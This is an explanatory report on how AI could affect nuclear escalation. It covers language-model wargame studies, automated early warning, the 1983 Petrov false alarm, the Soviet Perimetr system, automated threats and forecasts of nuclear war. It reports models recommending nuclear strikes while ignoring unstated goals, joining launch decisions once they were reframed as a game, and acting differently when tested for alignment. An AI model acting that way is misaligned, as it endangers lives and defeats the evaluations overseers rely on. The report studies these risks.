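The wording of a question can matter almost as much as its content. The 93 percent rate above came from an English prompt that told the model to reason in English. Without that instruction, the rate was 40 percent. Jensen and colleagues found smaller effects from sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. Those sentences increased the share of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and had no clear effect on the other five models.

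The country the model advised mattered more. Averaged across all eight models, 31 percent of the escalation answers chose a nuclear option when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10 percent when it advised the United States. The difference may reflect states' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. A quarter of the answers for China that the team reviewed cited the country's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The pattern may not hold outside nuclear policy. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark, also led by Jensen, in which models were most aggressive when they advised the United States or Britain.

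Lists of options can also force a model into an answer it would not otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers. In those cases, they mostly proposed combining the listed options or attached conditions to them. Several models in Touchent's study refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all of them took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game.

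More realistic scenarios may produce more moderate results. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, describes hundreds of simulations of future wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan. Keay gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames. Most games ended in stalemate or bargaining. Nuclear use was usually limited and came when a side was about to lose the conventional war. Keay's own exercises with people had pointed to a similar threshold. This similarity is only partly reassuring, because the model may simply have repeated the lessons it was given from human wargames.

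### From playing a president to advising a staff

In an example from Elbaum and Panter, a staff officer gives a language model reports of Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The model may produce several options, other officers discard some of them, and a commander chooses one or asks for something else. This case is more realistic than a language model commanding a nuclear state, which no one in these studies proposes.

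The relevant measure is then how much the model changes the commander's decision. If commanders would threaten nuclear force in 5 percent of such crises without a model and in 6 percent with one, its effect is one percentage point, even if the model recommends a threat 20 percent of the time. Jensen and colleagues leave this question to future research. The survey in which people saw a fake AI's advice to strike North Korea suggests the effect could be substantial, but it didn't use a real model or a real staff.

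Military staff also use models differently from any of these experiments. They can ask follow-up questions, and the military may give the model instructions and access to classified reports. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the basic model and needs its own tests. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports such a difference in its title.

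The tests are better evidence of what kinds of mistake to expect than of how common they will be. The most important mistake for an obedient system is that it may pursue the stated goal and ignore what nobody thought to write down. A human adviser whose president says "win this" knows that the president also wants the country's cities, and probably the enemy's, to survive. Many of Touchent's models launched as if the instruction covered everything that mattered. An officer under pressure could easily leave the same things out of an instruction.

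A model's advice is more likely to lead to a nuclear threat than to nuclear use. Models recommend threats far more often, leaders do sometimes make them, and a recommendation to use nuclear weapons would alarm the people who read it. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that readily suggests nuclear threats could make them seem normal.

### If both sides use similar models

Rival states might rely on the same model or on very similar ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of uniformity as a danger. For instance, if both models mistake a military exercise for preparations to attack, neither government will get advice to stay calm.

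Whether escalation is more likely when both states use the same model depends on how strongly the available models respond to attacks. Suppose half of all models recommend responses 1.2 times as strong as the attack they answer, and the other half recommend responses 0.8 times as strong. A clash grows if the product of the two states' multipliers is above 1. If both states use the same model, picked at random, this happens half the time. If each state picks its own model at random, it happens only a quarter of the time, because a mixed pair has a product of 0.96. But if the lower multiplier is 0.9, a mixed pair has a product of 1.08, so clashes grow in three quarters of random pairings and using the same model is safer.

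Rivals with the same model might also predict each other better, but one model can give the two sides very different advice. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked newer models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side, if the strike would kill 1,000 on the other. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States, but never struck the United States when it led China. This is an informal test on a personal blog, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. If the pattern carried over to real advice, the Chinese side would have good reason to use a different model.

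Researchers have let identical models play each other, but not in a way that isolates the effect of similarity. Rivera and colleagues used one model for all eight countries and ran no games between different models for comparison. Payne ran only one game of each model against a copy of itself. The two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level by turn 4, and their game finished in 7 turns. The two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two copies of Gemini reached the nuclear level on the first turn. These games used different scenarios, and only Gemini's had a deadline, so the different outcomes may have little to do with the models.

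A proper test would simulate the same crisis hundreds of times, pairing models with copies of themselves and with other models, and would have each model only advise a human team. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers still test their systems in isolation, even though those systems will soon interact with each other in use.

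## Automation in nuclear warning and launch

### From sensor to launch

A nuclear decision passes through several stages, and AI could affect it even if no machine is allowed to fire a missile. Satellites detect what looks like the heat of rocket engines over an enemy missile field. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the attack is real, and their superiors brief the head of state. If the head of state decides to retaliate, a command network carries the order to the crews, who launch the missiles. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so a country that wants to fire before it is hit must complete these stages in that time.

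| Stage | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Satellites see a launch, and radar sees the missile minutes later | Filter out sunlight, debris and faulty readings |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real | Combine the data and estimate the chance of an attack |
| Leader | The head of state hears a briefing and decides | Write the briefing and recommend options |
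| Order | A network transmits the order | Detect hackers, or send the order if the leaders are dead |
| Launch | Crews fire the weapons | Replace the crews, or steer a weapon after launch |

American warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

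Governments usually promise to keep a human in the loop, which mainly protects the last three stages. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that this promise is not enough, because it is unclear what human control means when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments or have no time to decide without them.

### The false alarm of 1983

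Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow where the Soviet Union monitored its early-warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launched from a base in the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the shift, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

Petrov later described that night in The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999). The reports came so quickly that the system had automatically alerted the general staff before he could judge them. In less than five minutes he decided the alarm was false. His instructors had always told him that an American attack would be massive, and "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." He also knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the satellites into service. Ground radar showed nothing,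 but this was weak evidence at first because radar cannot detect missiles until they rise above the horizon.

The satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as a missile launch. Programmers later rewrote the software meant to filter out such reflections.

By Petrov's own account, the alert had already gone up the chain of command, and he added his judgement that it was false. In many retellings, he kept the alarm to himself and so prevented a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that he decided not to report the warning, and that a report could have led the Soviet leadership to retaliate immediately.

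Experts disagree about how close the Soviet Union came to launching. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that since the late 1970s each side has come close to launching twice because of a false alarm. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, disagrees about 1983. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he says in Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025). Petrov was several levels below the people who could order a launch, false alarms were fairly common, and the higher command centres had procedures for checking them. Even if the leaders had believed the alarm, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. They would have fired after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

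Podvig's account of the procedure is much more specific than the popular story, and he is probably right that no launch was minutes away. But leaders under pressure can depart from a procedure, and what happened in the Kremlin that night is unknown. The alarm also came a few weeks after Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner, when the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was obsessed with the possibility of a surprise attack.

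The case is relevant to automation even if Podvig is right. The computer made the error, and Petrov caught it because he knew what a real attack should look like and how unreliable the satellites were. A program could take both into account, but only if its designers thought of them beforehand.

### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given night is 1 in 10,000, and a detector catches 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 nights without an attack. There would be about ten false alarms for every real one, so an alarm would mean an attack only about 9 percent of the time.

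If a second, independent detector with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of an attack rises to about 99 percent, because two false alarms would coincide on only one night in a million. It therefore helps to have both satellites, which detect a missile's heat, and radar, which detects the missile itself.

A shared flaw removes much of the gain even if it makes only a small fraction of false alarms set off both detectors. If every false alarm in one also sets off the other, the second alarm adds no information and the chance stays at 9 percent.

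| Share of false alarms with a cause that sets off both detectors | Chance that a double alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 100% | 9% |

American nuclear warning sensors were independent of each other, but their reports passed through the same computers, and errors in those computers caused false alarms. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts how, on 9 November 1979, American missile crews under the Great Plains received a warning of a massive Soviet strike and strapped themselves into their chairs. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. In both cases the satellites and radars had detected no attack, and officers found the mistake by checking directly with the sensor sites.

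AI that merges data from many sensors could create the same weakness. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for such a tool in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The tool is supposed to combine video, satellite images, radar and classified reports into one picture of missile and space threats within five seconds, and preferably within two. Its results could go to human analysts or directly into automated systems. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as a way to reduce confusion in missile defence. The request doesn't mention decisions about nuclear retaliation.

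Such a program could help by detecting that the radar contradicts the satellite. But if it has learned to treat a faint radar echo as a missile whenever a satellite has just reported a launch, an officer would see two confirmations when there was only one. The Defense Innovation Unit wants the software to show its reasoning, its confidence and the origin of its data, which would make this error easier to spot but may be hard to achieve. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain that its assessment is correct.

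How much a leader should believe an alarm also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. With the single detector above, a leader who thought the chance of an attack that night was 1 in a million should conclude that there is about a 0.1 percent chance the alarm is real, while a leader who thought it was 1 in 100 should conclude from the same alarm that the chance is 91 percent.

AI could make a false alarm more dangerous even if it is not connected to the warning system. If a program used for intelligence analysis has exaggerated an enemy's hostility for a week, perhaps in the confident tone that language models use in simulated crises, the leader will already think an attack is more likely when the alarm goes off.

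### The case for better warning

AI could also make false alarms rarer. If an attack came on about one night in 10,000, and AI cut the detector's false alarms over that many nights from about ten to one, a single alarm would mean an attack about half the time.

Agahi gives several examples of how this could work. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in the readings that suggest a broken sensor. Detecting broken sensors could be especially useful, because technical failures have caused several false nuclear alarms.

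Leaders could use the time that faster recognition saves to call the other side or wait for radar.

The benefits depend on the software's task. Armed forces have recorded many test launches, so a program can learn to recognise a missile. But they have never recorded a large nuclear attack, so a program that has to recognise one must learn from simulations, which reflect their designers' guesses about how such a war would begin. Agahi argues that judging whether a launch is a real threat requires an understanding of the political and military situation that AI may lack.

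Leaders will also trust a better detector more. But if it cuts false alarms tenfold, they would have to become more than ten times as likely to act on each one before the overall risk of a launch on a false alarm rose. That would be a very large change in behaviour, so better filtering is probably a net benefit, at least while officers can still check the original sensor data.

### Conventional strikes on nuclear command systems

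A fast, automated conventional war could lead to nuclear use even if no state had automated any part of its nuclear forces. Such a war could involve strikes on nuclear command systems, make a state fear losing its hidden missiles, or leave leaders less time to decide.

Some states use the same satellites, radars and communication lines for conventional and nuclear forces. Destroying a communications centre may help an attacker win a conventional battle, but it may also cut off the enemy's leaders from their nuclear missiles. The leaders cannot tell which effect the attacker wanted. If they think a nuclear strike will come next, they may use their own weapons while they can still send orders, which would be inadvertent escalation.

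Automation makes an accidental strike on systems that serve nuclear forces more likely by increasing the number of targets. Suppose a campaign against a nuclear state hits 10,000 targets in a month, roughly the American pace in Iran. If one in 2,000 also serves the state's nuclear forces, the attacker hits about five such targets. Planners can tell the software to avoid known nuclear sites, but states keep many details of their command systems secret. The software also depends on its database, and the planners of the strike on the school in Minab seem to have relied on one that was years out of date.

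States don't always respond to such strikes with nuclear weapons. Russia did not when Ukrainian drones damaged one of its early-warning radars at Armavir in May 2024. This is somewhat reassuring, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think the strike was preparation for a nuclear attack. The same damage from an American missile would have been much more alarming.

### Fear for hidden missiles

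Nuclear states hide part of their arsenal so that it will survive an attack. Missiles have become accurate enough to destroy silos, whose locations are known, so the United States, Russia and China also put nuclear weapons on submarines or mobile launchers. AI could help an enemy find these weapons by combining data from many sensors and recognising launchers automatically.

Suppose a state has 100 mobile missiles, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is only 0.6 percent, and on average five survive. If the attacker's chance of destroying each missile is 99 percent, it gets all 100 about 37 percent of the time. It needs 99.9 percent to do so about 90 percent of the time. (This assumes that each missile's fate is independent. If all the missiles depend on the same kind of camouflage, an attacker who learns to see through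 it might find them all at once.)

An attacker would therefore need almost perfect software to be confident of escaping retaliation. But the state with the mobile missiles would be frightened well before the software got that good. At 95 percent, it would have to expect only five of its 100 missiles to survive, and the attacker's missile defences might stop those.

After three workshops at RAND in 2017, Geist and Lohn argued in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that such software only has to seem capable to be destabilising. They suggested that a capability that almost works might be even more dangerous than one that does, because it could alarm a rival into acting while leaving that rival with enough missiles to do terrible damage.

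The threat to destroy mobile missiles is also more believable if the attacker can use conventional weapons, because few leaders would believe that a rival would start a nuclear war over a minor dispute. Geist and Lohn describe three ways such a threat could end in nuclear use: the threatened state might fire its missiles before it loses them, it might retaliate after a failed attempt to disarm it, or the crisis might cause an accident.

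The workshop participants disagreed about whether AI could find the missiles. A group of mostly nuclear-security experts thought it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI that generates fake data, thought states would be able to fool the software. AI has improved greatly since then, but this doesn't settle the question, because better AI can also design better decoys.

Fear that the United States could find Russia's mobile missiles has already affected Russian planning, according to Geist and Lohn. Around 2000, Russia expected to rely on these missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It later invested in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, apparently because of this fear. A silo is unlikely to survive an attack without extra defences, so Russia has more reason to launch while an attack is under way, and less time to find out whether an alarm is false.

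Russia also began developing Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a huge warhead, which became public in 2015. Radio signals travel poorly through water, so the drone has to navigate past American defences on its own. At 100 km per hour, it would take about 50 hours to travel 5,000 km. If Russia and the United States agreed to a ceasefire during that time, Russia might have no way to recall the drone.

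### Shorter warning

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, detection and assessment take eight, briefing the leader takes four, and transmitting the order and launching take five. The leader then has 13 minutes to decide. If a submarine near the coast fires a missile that arrives in 12 minutes, the country cannot launch before it lands, because the steps other than the decision take 17. Software that cut detection and assessment from eight minutes to two would give the leader one minute to decide.

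Several new weapons reduce the available time further. Schwartz and Horowitz list hypersonic weapons, cruise missiles that are hard to detect, and underwater drones with nuclear warheads. Conventional war could have a similar effect as AI speeds it up. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that a state afraid of losing a conventional war very quickly may want to automate its nuclear command. It might otherwise lose its leaders before they can give an order, which strategists call decapitation.

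A leader whose submarines are safe can wait to see whether an attack is real, because the submarines could still retaliate afterward. Shorter warning times are therefore most dangerous for a state whose missiles are easy to find.

### The Soviet Dead Hand

In the last years of the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so they built a partly automatic retaliation system. According to Geist and Lohn, Soviet leaders reportedly considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed Dead Hand, that would have launched the surviving missiles. They seem to have rejected it in favour of a version called Perimetr, which keeps a person in the loop. Many writers use both names for Perimetr.

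Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked. After someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, who could then decide whether to launch.

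Such a system can make a crisis safer. A leader who receives an uncertain alarm may feel pressure to launch at once, because there might be no later chance. With Perimetr switched on, a Soviet leader could wait, because the Soviet Union could still retaliate if the alarm was real. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system to deter a nuclear attack.

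The danger is that the conditions can be met for other reasons. In a conventional war, ordinary strikes might already have cut the link to the leadership. One nuclear explosion, perhaps an accident with one of the country's own warheads, would then be enough to transfer authority to the bunker. The officer there would know little about the situation and might have nobody to ask. An officer could still hesitate, as Petrov did, whereas the rejected version would have launched under the same conditions.

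### Do automated threats work better?

States might also automate nuclear launch to frighten others. A nuclear threat against another nuclear state is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A computer would not take retaliation into account unless it was programmed to, so a leader could hand it the decision to commit to a threat that no sensible person would carry out. Players in RAND's wargame similarly signalled resolve by giving their conventional machines more autonomy.

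Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, people control the Russian weapons. In the other, Putin announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has turned the system on.

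The first experiment had 800 participants from the general public, each of whom saw one version. Each version stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second, with about 1,060 people, left out who would make the final decision because a real system might allow a human override. The third had 117 members of parliament, who saw both versions in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

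| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No significant difference | Support for using force 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

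In the 2023 experiment, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed using force, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. But 42 to 47 percent of each group still supported using force in defiance of Putin.

Members of parliament thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out either threat (39.1 percent for the automated one and 38.5 percent for the other), yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it. The politicians may also have thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

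The nine-point difference also looks smaller on the original seven-point scale, where automation moved the politicians' average answer by only 0.18 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also included a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat under human control changed the average by 0.39 points, about twice as much as automation did, so making the threat explicit seems to have mattered more than automating it.

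The experiments also made automated threats easier to believe than they would be in reality. Participants were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, but a real government would not let its enemy inspect the code. A leader could therefore falsely claim to have automated the launch, which would be much safer than doing it, and other governments would have good reason to suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a small chance that the threat is real might make a government back down.

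Suppose a leader takes the nine points at face value and thinks that automating the threat would make NATO nine percentage points more likely to back down. If the system has a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake, automation is worthwhile only if the harm from the war would be less than nine times the benefit of winning the dispute. Nearly all leaders would reject that gamble, but one who was losing a war and expected to die after a defeat might accept it.

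Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries not to build such systems. They also think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. The experiments are decent evidence that an automated threat could help a desperate government somewhat, but they don't show that it would help much.

### How far states have gone

The United States does not seem to be rushing to put AI into its nuclear forces. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp wrote that such work was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some continues, for example on protecting nuclear command networks from hackers, but the department is concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work.

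The Nuclear Threat Initiative sounds more alarmed and calls AI's potential role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality". The two views are compatible, because the intelligence software the Pentagon is adopting for other purposes could also influence what a president hears in a nuclear crisis. The military could become more likely to misjudge an alarm even if its launch procedures stay the same.

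The United States also has little reason to automate a launch, since its submarines give it a secure second-strike capability. A state that fears a strike on its leadership or is losing a conventional war should be more tempted, and much less is known about such states. Russia, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, has made no public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. According to Russian media reports cited by Geist and Lohn, Perimetr still exists and uses some kind of AI.

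## How large the harm could be and how likely it is

A clash between two groups of uncrewed boats could destroy every boat and kill nobody. It would become a global catastrophe only if the machines went on to kill enormous numbers of people, or if the fighting led to nuclear war. In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least one million people across several regions within a few years.

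### Mass killing by autonomous weapons

Maas and colleagues think swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to kill a million people in the near future. Cost is one of their reasons, though a fairly weak one. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons, has estimated that a small drone that kills one person could cost as little as $100. If half the drones hit, killing 100,000 people takes 200,000 drones, or $20 million. Aguirre doubles this to $40 million to cover delivery, which makes $400 per death. At that price a million deaths would cost $400 million, which a large state could easily afford.

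But a state with nuclear weapons already has cheaper ways to kill on this scale. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb, so Aguirre's $40 million would buy eight, not counting the aircraft to drop them. Maas and colleagues expect militaries to add swarms to their nuclear arsenals rather than replace them.

Their argument about production is out of date. It relied on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 military attack drones in the following decade, but Ukraine alone made about 2.2 million drones of all kinds in 2024. At Aguirre's hit rate, two million drones would be enough to kill a million people.

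That hit rate is probably far too high. Ukraine and Russia use millions of drones a year against each other, but the whole war has killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. People under attack use jammers, nets and guns, or go indoors. If each death took 20 drones, killing a million people would take 20 million drones. Alexey Turchin, who studies catastrophic risks, thinks swarms could become a global danger only if drones cost less than about $1 each, defences lagged behind, and militaries adopted swarms as a strategic weapon.

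Killing a million civilians this way would also normally require someone to order it, which would be misuse rather than an accident caused by competition. Small drones have short ranges and their batteries soon run out, so an accidental clash would mostly destroy other machines and the soldiers near them, except where a large city lies close to a front line, as Seoul does.

Zachary Kallenborn, a drone warfare expert quoted by Maas and colleagues, thinks a drone swarm could do as much damage as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed at least 214,000 people. A swarm that spread a deadly virus could kill many more, but the virus would then be the main danger.

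### Deaths in a nuclear war

Nuclear weapons could kill far more people, both in the explosions and through hunger. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and cool the Earth. Harvests would then fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues modelled six nuclear wars of different sizes. CBS News reported their results for the smallest and the largest.

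| | India and Pakistan | United States and its allies against Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons used | About 100 | 4,400 |
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
| Direct deaths | 27 million | 360 million |
| Deaths from famine after two years | 255 million | More than 5 billion |

For comparison, the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 put about one million tonnes of smoke into the upper atmosphere, according to The Conversation's *Even a limited nuclear war would starve millions of people*.

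Famine accounts for at least nine in ten deaths in both wars, so the total depends mostly on how much food people could still grow and share. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, Xia's team assumed international food trade would stop completely and people would adapt only a little. A 2024 study by Rivers and colleagues found that many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths could be prevented if trade continued and governments cooperated and adapted quickly. But a 2025 study by Jehn and colleagues found that even a smaller nuclear war would severely disrupt trade.

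Xia's assumptions are close to the worst case, and the hopeful result requires governments to cooperate unusually well just after a nuclear war, so the actual outcome would probably fall between the two.

Scientists also disagree about how nuclear war would affect the climate. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review commissioned by the US Congress, found the greatest uncertainty at the start of the causal chain, in how much cities would burn and smoke, and at the end, in how people would respond to the damage. Uncertainty also accumulates from each step to the next. The review left out radioactive fallout, which would add to the deaths. The Exchange Monitor reported that, at the review's launch, the National Academies advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

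Such a war would be a global catastrophe whichever side of this dispute is right, since 27 million direct deaths would be enough. But a government might use only one or two nuclear weapons. A single one could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a city, but far fewer if used against a group of warships.

Human extinction is a much stronger claim than billions of deaths. Even if 5 billion people died, about 3 billion would survive. Maas and colleagues cite analyses in which humanity survives the loss of more than 90 percent of its population, though others reply that a slower collapse could follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people live in many different places and conditions, so evidence for an enormous disaster doesn't suggest that everyone would die. The paper gives no probability for either outcome.

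### What forecasters say

In several surveys, people have estimated how likely nuclear war is. The table gives each group's median estimate, meaning that half the group gave a higher figure and half a lower one. Superforecasters are people who have predicted world events unusually well in forecasting tournaments.

| Year | Who answered | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% |
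| 2005 | 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% |
| 2022 | 12 experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 1.8% |
| 2024 | 110 experts | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 5% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% |

The 2024 figures come from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which also compiles the earlier ones. It reports the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. The participants spent a median of nine hours on the survey and explained their answers in writing, but few of them came from Eastern Europe or East Asia. The experts' answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 1 to 18.5 percent.

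All of these numbers are judgements, and they are hard to test against history. The experts' 5 percent chance by 2045 is about 0.24 percent a year, and the superforecasters' 1 percent chance is about 0.05 percent a year. If the experts' annual figure had applied since 1945, the world would have had an 82 percent chance of avoiding such a war until now. With the superforecasters' figure, the chance would have been 96 percent, so the absence of such a war is compatible with both.

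The answers are also hard to reconcile. Superforecasters in 2022 gave a higher probability to a war that kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, than superforecasters in 2024 gave to one that kills at least 10 million. The larger war can't be more likely, because it would also meet the 10 million threshold. The groups differed and the 2022 question covered five more years, but these differences hardly explain the gap.

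These medians cover nuclear war from every cause, so none of them is an estimate of the danger from military AI. A more relevant question in the 2024 survey was how likely a government is to launch nuclear weapons before 2030 because it wrongly believes it is under attack. The median expert said 1.3 percent and the median superforecaster 0.1 percent. Both said such a launch would triple their forecast of a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people, to about 15 percent for the experts and 3 percent for the superforecasters. They evidently think a war that deadly would be unlikely even after a mistaken launch.

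*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* models the risk as the rate of smaller wars multiplied by three probabilities: that great powers join on opposite sides, that their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and that nobody defuses that pressure. A low value for the last probability would explain why the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers despite its dangers. Between 1977 and 1984, for instance, American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a launch, the total risk over those eight years was about 11 percent. The paper assesses only whether AI would raise or lower each factor and gives no overall probability.

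A precise figure for the chance that AI will cause a nuclear war deserves suspicion unless it comes with a method that others can check. Anyone citing such a figure should at least say who made the estimate, when, for what event and over what period. These details are easily lost. For example, Williams and colleagues describe a 2015 poll of 50 experts in two ways, as a 5 percent chance of a major nuclear war within 25 years and as a 6.8 percent chance by 2030.

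*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a better procedure. The same experts estimate each step of a scenario separately, give a range for each, and discuss their answers. The result is still a judgement, but readers can see which steps they disagree with.

### Multiplying the links

A rough calculation shows why estimates of the danger from automated clashes can differ so much. A clash counts as automated here if the forces of two nuclear powers fire at each other without a person approving each shot. The chance that such clashes lead to nuclear use depends on how many there are, what share of them grow into a war, and what share of those wars reach nuclear use. All the values below are invented. The last column shows the risk over a decade when one of these factors moves between its low and high values and the other two stay at their middle values.

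| Link | Low | Middle | High | Risk per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated clashes per decade | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.03% to 3% |
| Share that grow into a war | 1% | 5% | 25% | 0.06% to 1.5% |
| Share of those wars that reach nuclear use | 2% | 6% | 20% | 0.1% to 1% |

The three middle values give a risk of nuclear use of 0.3% per decade (1 × 5% × 6%). The low values give 0.002%, and the high values give about 40%.

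The number of clashes is the largest source of uncertainty. No such clash is known to have happened, so one per century is a reasonable guess, but one per year is conceivable if rivals put large automated forces close together and let them return fire.

The share of incidents that grow into a war is also very uncertain. It depends partly on how strongly each side's software responds to an attack and partly on how governments react to the first deaths. Past incidents suggest that the share is low, but people controlled the response to them.

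The 2024 survey offers some guidance on the last link, from fighting to nuclear catastrophe. The median expert said that fighting between China and the United States that killed 500 people would multiply the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 1.8, which would raise a 5 percent forecast to 9 percent. The median superforecaster said it would double the risk, raising a 1 percent forecast to 2 percent. The chance of any nuclear use should be higher, since a government could use a few weapons without killing 10 million people.

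The links may also influence each other. If clashes happened every year, the world would probably be tense, and each clash would be more likely to grow into a war. But governments might get better at handling clashes after the first few. The calculation also leaves out other routes to nuclear use, such as false alarms and the fear of losing hidden missiles.

### Does AI add much to nuclear risk?

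One reason to think AI adds little to the risk is that nuclear war was already possible without it. The forecasters in the 2024 survey worried most about fighting between nuclear powers and the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries and groups. The median participant would not have changed their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, although this is one of the main ways AI is supposed to undermine deterrence.

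Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early-warning systems could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gave leaders more time to decide. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* says AI will probably make a great-power war somewhat more likely, but that the increase may be small.

Others think AI adds a great deal to the risk. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that people may become observers of "machine-driven escalation spirals they initiated but cannot control." She calls the integration of AI into nuclear command the most serious long-term risk. An article in War on the Rocks argues that hasty integration without enough safeguards could "dramatically heighten" the risk of unintended nuclear escalation, but neither source gives a probability.

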